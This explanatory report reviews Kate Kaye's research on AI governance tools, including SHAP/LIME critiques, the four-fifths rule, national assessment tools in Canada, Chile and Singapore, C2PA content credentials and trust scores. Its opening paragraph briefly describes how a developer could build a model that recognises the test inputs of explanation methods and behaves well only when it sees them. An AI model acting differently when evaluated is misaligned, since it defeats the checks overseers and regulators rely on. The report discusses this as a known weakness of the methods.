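A dishonest developer could also game both methods. They work partly by feeding a model artificial inputs, so the developer could build a model that recognises those inputs and behaves well only when it sees them. Kaye and Dixon cite a well-known attack of this general kind as evidence that neither method did what it was supposed to. For high-stakes decisions, some of the researchers they quote would rather use a model simple enough for people to read directly than a complicated one with an explanation attached. This avoids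 the problem where a simple model is accurate enough, but many of the systems that governments now want explained are neural networks, which nobody can read directly.

### How much the 38% figure shows

The criterion "mention, recommend, or incorporate" is easy to meet. The US Government Accountability Office made the list because its framework gives AI Fairness 360 as one example of guidance to consider when setting goals. India's paper mentions SHAP and LIME briefly. An earlier Veritas document says banks could use either method but warns that such techniques "may themselves introduce bias", which is much the same point Kaye and Dixon make. AI Verify differs from these three because it runs SHAP, but each of the four counts once.

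The sample is also so small that one tool more or less would change the result by more than five percentage points, and Kaye and Dixon chose it partly to cover every region. The main text refers to six national government tools that mention SHAP or LIME, but the detailed list has four. The larger number may come from the wider group of more than 30.

Kaye and Dixon found that seven tools referred to methods with known weaknesses. They did not run the tools on any AI system, trace a bad decision to a tool, or measure any harm. Descriptions in the press were broader than these findings support. Kaye told Hendrix that 38% of the tools "included faulty AI fixes", and VentureBeat used almost the same phrase. Andrews wrote that more than a third had "critical flaws".

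"Off-label" describes the use of the four-fifths rule much better than the use of SHAP or LIME. The 1978 guidelines weren't written for credit scoring in Singapore, whereas LIME's developers made it to explain machine learning models, and people use it for that. The complaint about SHAP and LIME is a different but serious one, that they don't explain complex models reliably enough.

The finding is still useful because governments copy each other's guidance, and an official who finds a method in an OECD catalogue will probably assume that someone has checked it. Kaye and Dixon's criticism of the four-fifths rule also had support from those who enforce the rule. In June 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, called it "worrisome" when employers or vendors suggested that meeting the 80% mark was enough.

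### The OECD's answer and the proposed repairs

Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation knew about the concerns and agreed with them. She said it could not vet every tool in the catalogue and did not endorse any of them. It was working on a way for people to report problems with particular tools.

Perset's answer is reasonable for a large open catalogue, but it leaves the checking to officials who consult the catalogue because they can't check the tools themselves. Kaye and Dixon want the hosts of such catalogues to act as gatekeepers. Dixon had helped create the OECD's catalogue, and Kaye belongs to one of its expert groups, according to the OECD's biography of her. Despite these ties, they criticised the catalogue, though they also recommended a bigger role for it.

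Kaye and Dixon take most of their remedies from quality management in other industries. Each tool should come with documentation that gives its developer, its date, any test results, and when people should and shouldn't use it. Publishers should test tools, including by trying to break them, and repeat the tests in a regular cycle of planning, checking and revision. Users should have somewhere to complain. Kaye and Dixon also want publishers to disclose who funded and supplied each tool, because companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google build AI systems and also help create the methods for judging them.

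Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard-setting* highlighted the proposals for institutions. Kaye and Dixon asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to recommend how to build and evaluate governance tools, and the OECD to write a best-practice framework for catalogues. Dixon told VentureBeat that both organizations were willing to help and that six months of concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvement.

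Better labels would have helped with the four-fifths rule, since "for US hiring, as a first check only" would deter most people from using it where it doesn't apply. They would help less with SHAP, because data scientists overlook its weaknesses even though researchers discuss them openly. Quality procedures are also limited, because a publisher can follow every step and still measure the wrong thing. Kaye and Dixon's most promising suggestion for that problem is measurement modelling, which means checking whether a number captures what a policy is meant to achieve before anyone adopts it. Raghavan and Kim more specifically propose that developers of hiring tools test whether a model is equally accurate for each group, as well as how many people it selects. Developers can usually do this because they know how the people in their training data turned out.

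### Disparate impact after 2025

US policy has since turned against the legal idea behind the rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order also told them to reconsider pending cases and look for ways to override state protections, according to Banks et al. (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*. That December the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact part of its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law for programmes that receive federal money. It took no public comment first, as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights points out in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026).

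The EEOC also took down its 2023 guidance on hiring software. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* describes the guidance as endorsing the four-fifths rule, but Raghavan and Kim read it as a reminder that the rule is a rule of thumb and no substitute for a statistical test. The guidance covered only whether a selection tool has a disproportionate effect, not whether it measures anything relevant to the job.

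The order can't repeal the employment law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition that opposes the order, expects states and private plaintiffs to keep enforcing the doctrine. US employers now have less reason to fear a federal investigation over a ratio of 0.75, but applicants can still sue, and a ratio of 0.84 won't necessarily protect the employer.

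## What has Kaye found since about tools in use and the measurement of trust?

*Risky Analysis* left open what happens when an organisation uses a governance tool. In 2024 Kaye began publishing interviews with people who had used such tools. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) compares tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore. She concludes that tools need proper assessment before release, but that some faults may stay hidden until people use the tools. She presented the paper that summer at the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness in Eindhoven.

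### Canada's risk questionnaire

Since April 2019, Canadian federal agencies have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that automate decisions. Kaye (2024) explains the scoring in *AI Governance on the Ground*. Officials answer questions about a system's design, algorithm and data, the kind of decision involved and its likely impact. The answers carry points, and more points mean a higher risk level and stricter requirements. Using personal data, for example, adds points. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which runs the process, sets the points by judging the relative importance of each question.

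Agencies assess their own systems and don't have to consult the Secretariat. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but were still uneven. IT departments often did the early ones, and he thought technical staff might lack the legal and social knowledge to do them well. The Secretariat has kept changing the questionnaire, adding questions about personal and de-identified data. In 2023 it began requiring agencies to examine how a system affects particular groups, such as women or older people.

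Agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, including one for a tool that looks for air cargo that might contain explosives. Nearly half covered systems at the immigration department. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, has criticised the process, but the assessments are the main public source of information on the software that sorts his clients' applications. He was surprised when the department also published its gender and age analysis of a tool that sorts work permit applications from young people. Lawyers had asked for such documents before, with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, country of origin and medical requests affect how the tool categorises applicants.

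Tao got more from that document than he could have from a risk score. An agency uses the score to decide how careful to be, while a lawyer challenging a refusal needs to know which factors the software used.

The published assessments also cover only a small part of the government's AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines Canada's first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems. The register is newer than Kaye's count, and many of the systems on it may not need an assessment. Still, outsiders can't learn from the assessments alone what AI the government uses.

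### Chile's medical claims

SUSESO, Chile's social security and medical insurance agency, is the last government body where workers can appeal over pay during medical leave. About 80 people there handled around 200,000 claims in 2023, and roughly 20,000 were pending when Kaye spoke to the agency in 2024. Rodrigo Moya, who manages its technology projects, told her that most claimants have lower incomes and may need the money for bills.

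Kaye (2024), in *When Purchasing AI, Chile’s Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples with ...*, follows two of Moya's projects. In one, SUSESO was developing a model to speed up medical leave claims. The model uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the mistakes of the ones before it. The other was an audit of a model the agency already used for mental health claims, such as depression after harassment at work.

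SUSESO had to use a bidding template from ChileCompra, the government's procurement agency, to choose suppliers for both projects. The template required suppliers to evaluate and document a model's accuracy, transparency and bias. GobLab, a public innovation lab at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, helped SUSESO with this work and joined weekly meetings about the medical leave model.

The evaluators used two measures of bias, among other tools. Statistical parity difference subtracts one group's approval rate from another's, and the disparate impact ratio divides one rate by the other, as the four-fifths rule does. If a model approved 72% of women's claims and 80% of men's, the difference would be 8 percentage points and the ratio 0.9. Neither measure shows whether the refusals were correct. A model that wrongly refused one valid claim in twenty, at the same rate for men and women, could still get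 a perfect result on both. If half of SUSESO's 200,000 claims a year were valid, such a model would wrongly refuse 5,000 of them.

Moya told Kaye he also worried that people who want to fully automate decisions can use a good bias result to support their case, even though the model may still seriously harm some claimants. He wanted models to help staff decide faster, with a person making the final decision. ChileCompra's template gave no guidance on how people and software should share the work, and Kaye heard about the same gap from agencies elsewhere.

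Moya also found the template "rigid". It gave more weight to price and competition than to a supplier's experience with bias, data protection and explainability. Even so, he credited it with forcing suppliers to analyse the impact of their systems and helping to convince colleagues in areas such as finance that bias mattered. He admitted that he had needed the push himself, because deadlines and budgets left little time for ethical questions. The World Privacy Forum podcast episode *Why Rodrigo Moya Changed His Mind about Chile’s AI Governance Tool* covers his story in more detail.

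ChileCompra withdrew the template in December 2023, after about a year, to adapt it to a new procurement law. It published similar guidance that month, but agencies don't have to follow it. The template had been mandatory, which Moya had found useful.

### Singapore's AI Verify

Companies use AI Verify voluntarily to show that they are developing AI responsibly. It combines software tests with a checklist. Besides running SHAP, the tests calculate fairness measures and check how much a model's accuracy falls when its inputs change slightly, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem*. For the checklist, a company supplies documents on matters that software can't test, such as how it assesses risks. ITU's *U4SSC Case study Singapore* lists Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines among the participants.

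Such tests suit a model that makes a prediction from a table or an image. Generative AI is harder to test. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* describes how Resaro, an AI assessment company, tested a Singapore Airlines search assistant that retrieves documents and uses a language model to write an answer from them. An assistant like this can give a wrong answer because it retrieved the wrong document, even if the language model used that document correctly.

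Kaye covered AI Verify in three podcast episodes in the spring of 2026. Jason Tamara Widjaja, who runs AI at the drug company MSD, told her that testers need to inspect the whole system, not just the model inside it. He also said that suitable metrics are hard to choose and warned that testers might not get access to the systems used in the riskiest situations, according to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy On The Ground* (2026).

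April Chin, Resaro's co-chief executive, described similar obstacles for outside auditors in the World Privacy Forum's *The Evolution of Singapore's AI Verify Episode II* (2026). Chin has first-hand experience of the problem, but Resaro sells assessments and would benefit from better access. Resaro is also one of a small group of companies AI Verify has invited to be "premier" members. The World Privacy Forum acknowledges that some people might question how closely the project works with industry.

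### Do some faults appear only in use?

Kaye concludes cautiously that it "may be necessary" to use some tools to find their shortcomings, and one clear example would be enough to support that. A careful reader could have found some of the faults in advance. In Chile, the template emphasized price and lacked guidance about human decisions from the start. But nobody could have learned from reading the template that it would change how finance staff thought about bias, and Canada's Secretariat had to see completed assessments before it could tell that IT departments were struggling with them.

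Three countries are too few to show how common such faults are. Kaye's accounts of Canada and Chile also rely on interviews with a handful of people, some of whom run the tools, and she doesn't compare the agencies in those countries with agencies that have no tool. It therefore remains unclear whether the tools lead to better decisions for claimants or immigrants.

Learning from use also harms the people whose claims an agency gets wrong. The agency could reduce this risk by first trying a model, and the tool for assessing it, on claims it has already settled.

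Kaye publishes longer interviews on *Privacy on the Ground*, the World Privacy Forum podcast she hosts and produces. In *Assessing Chile's Medical Claims Model*, GobLab researcher Mariana Germán talks for almost an hour about the measures she used at SUSESO and their limits.

World Privacy Forum has also urged the US government to support repeatable tests of governance tools, according to its *AI Governance* page. It sent NIST seven recommendations on the agency's draft plan for synthetic content, including a warning about what metadata can reveal. The page doesn't credit these views to Kaye personally. She belongs to an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability, according to her biography there.

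### Content credentials

Kaye's longest recent study is about content credentials, a technical standard for attaching signed metadata about origin and edits to an image, video or other file. The standard is also known as C2PA, after the coalition of organisations that develops it. World Privacy Forum published the study, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, in September 2025. Kaye did the interviews and most of the research and writing, and Dixon edited it and contributed analysis.

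A camera or editing program that supports the standard records statements about a file, such as where someone took a photo or whether they edited it with AI. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the statements and the hash together, using a certificate from an authority that vouches for the signer. Anyone who opens the file with compatible software can check that the file still matches its hash, that the signature is genuine and that the authority is on a list of trusted authorities.

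C2PA (2025) points out that secure websites have relied on the same kind of certificate for decades. That is a good reason to trust the signatures, but a valid signature doesn't prove that a picture or its caption is accurate. Someone could sign a genuine photo of a flood with the wrong date in the caption. The standard also can't detect AI images, because it only records what people and programs have declared.

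Kaye and Dixon found that the same records can expose people, because they may include a photographer's name and exact location. Users can remove only some of this information, and C2PA warns in its own documentation that removed details "may still be accessible". Some creators want their names attached to their work everywhere, but others, such as people filming a protest, have good reason to stay anonymous.

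Other researchers share the concern. SMPTE's *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), a talk at a film and television engineers' conference, reported substantial weaknesses in newsrooms, where exposure could put reporters in physical danger. The human rights group WITNESS examined similar risks in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*.

In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) replies that people can sign files under a pseudonym or anonymously. This would help a protester whose main risk is the name on the certificate. Paquin deals only with the signer's privacy, however, and signing this way would help less if the file also recorded the photographer's exact location.

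Paquin also imagines online platforms prioritizing files with a verified origin, much as the web moved to secure connections. That could reward honest publishers, but Kaye and Dixon warn that the absence of credentials can count against a file. Platforms and editing programs often strip metadata, so an honest photographer's files could lose their credentials.

Kaye and Dixon asked whether C2PA "relates" to privacy, identity and trust, and the answer was almost bound to be yes. The study is more useful for explaining how the standard works. Its evidence of harm comes largely from C2PA's own list of possible problems rather than from actual cases of harm.

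### Trust Control

Kaye's work on content credentials made her curious about trust scores, numbers meant to measure how far a person, a source, a file or a software agent can be trusted. She spent nearly a year on the subject on a fellowship from Oregon State University and Oregon Humanities, and released a seven-part podcast in July 2026. In *Trust Control*, Kaye (2026) describes the series as part history, part philosophy and part "admittedly hokey" satire.

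Kaye made the podcast separately from her work at the World Privacy Forum. In an August 2026 interview for Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB), *Portland independent journalist's new podcast explores trust in the age of AI*, Sadiq (2026) introduces her as an independent journalist and doesn't mention the group. But Tech Policy Press listed her as its deputy director in January, the group's own podcast did so in late May, and she told OPB about "separate research work that I do", so she was probably still deputy director.

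Kaye traces the measurement of trust to research on propaganda during the Second World War and to Cold War work that the US military helped fund. Management scholars later studied trust between people at work. In 1995 Roger Mayer and two colleagues proposed that we trust others when we think they are able, well-meaning and honest. Thirty years later, Mayer helped write a framework for studying whether people can trust AI, according to NC State's *Can We Trust AI* (2025). He argues that trust is critical if people are to base important decisions on AI.

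Bran Knowles, a British researcher, told Kaye that people don't really assess AI in the way such models imply, and that they use ChatGPT because everyone else does and they have to keep up. Kaye adds that employees whose boss insists on an AI tool have to use it whether or not they trust it. If Knowles is right, a company can't take heavy use of a tool as evidence that its staff trust it.

The episode on media tells the story of a photographer who makes tintypes, photographs produced on metal plates by a 19th-century process. She scanned some of them and attached content credentials to the digital copies. As the images moved across the internet and different platforms, software began to report their credentials as invalid. She feared that people would take this to mean AI had generated the pictures. Kaye told OPB that neither the original photos nor the scans had changed, and she blamed the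 design of the method used to assess them.

The photographer's fear is reasonable, because few viewers will know that "invalid" describes the credentials and not the picture. Kaye didn't tell OPB exactly what had failed, or whether anyone had mistaken the tintypes for AI images. Clearer wording would help with the misunderstanding, but the photographer would still have lost the proof of origin she had added.

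Startups have also begun selling trust scores for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Kaye gives the example of an agent that buys parts for a company and has to decide whether to give a supplier's agent a credit card number. Michael Fauscette (OPB spells his name "Fassett") runs a startup that helps businesses use agents. He told Kaye that in the new model trust is "verifiable", "continuous", "machine-readable" and "scored".

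The case for this is fairly strong where software deals with software. An agent can't get a feeling about a supplier, and a person couldn't vet hundreds of them quickly enough. A score that updates after every deal is better than no check. But it works best for deals like those already on record, and a supplier could fill small orders honestly to win one large enough to be worth cheating on. The score may also come from another AI system, and someone then has to decide whether to trust that system.

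Fauscette also talks about a "hybrid workforce" of people and agents, and Kaye's main concern is that employers will judge both by the same measures. This makes sense for some purposes, since a company should check anyone or anything that asks for its payroll records, but it works less well for judging character. For example, a log might record that someone opened files at 3 a.m. but not that they were up with a sick child.

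Kaye says she is raising questions. She told OPB, "I'm not coming at it with an opinion per se," and said she wasn't calling the change good or bad. But she also said the idea of trust scores had disturbed her, and she is plainly sceptical of a slogan she kept hearing from consultants and technology executives, that trust is "no longer a feeling". Her own idea of trust comes from her grandmother, who taught her to make bread by feeling with her hands whether the water was warm enough for the yeast.

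She also wondered whether people might one day want a computed score before talking to a stranger. The interviewer, Dave Miller, had expected her to say that people would come to value meeting in person more. Kaye thought both could happen.
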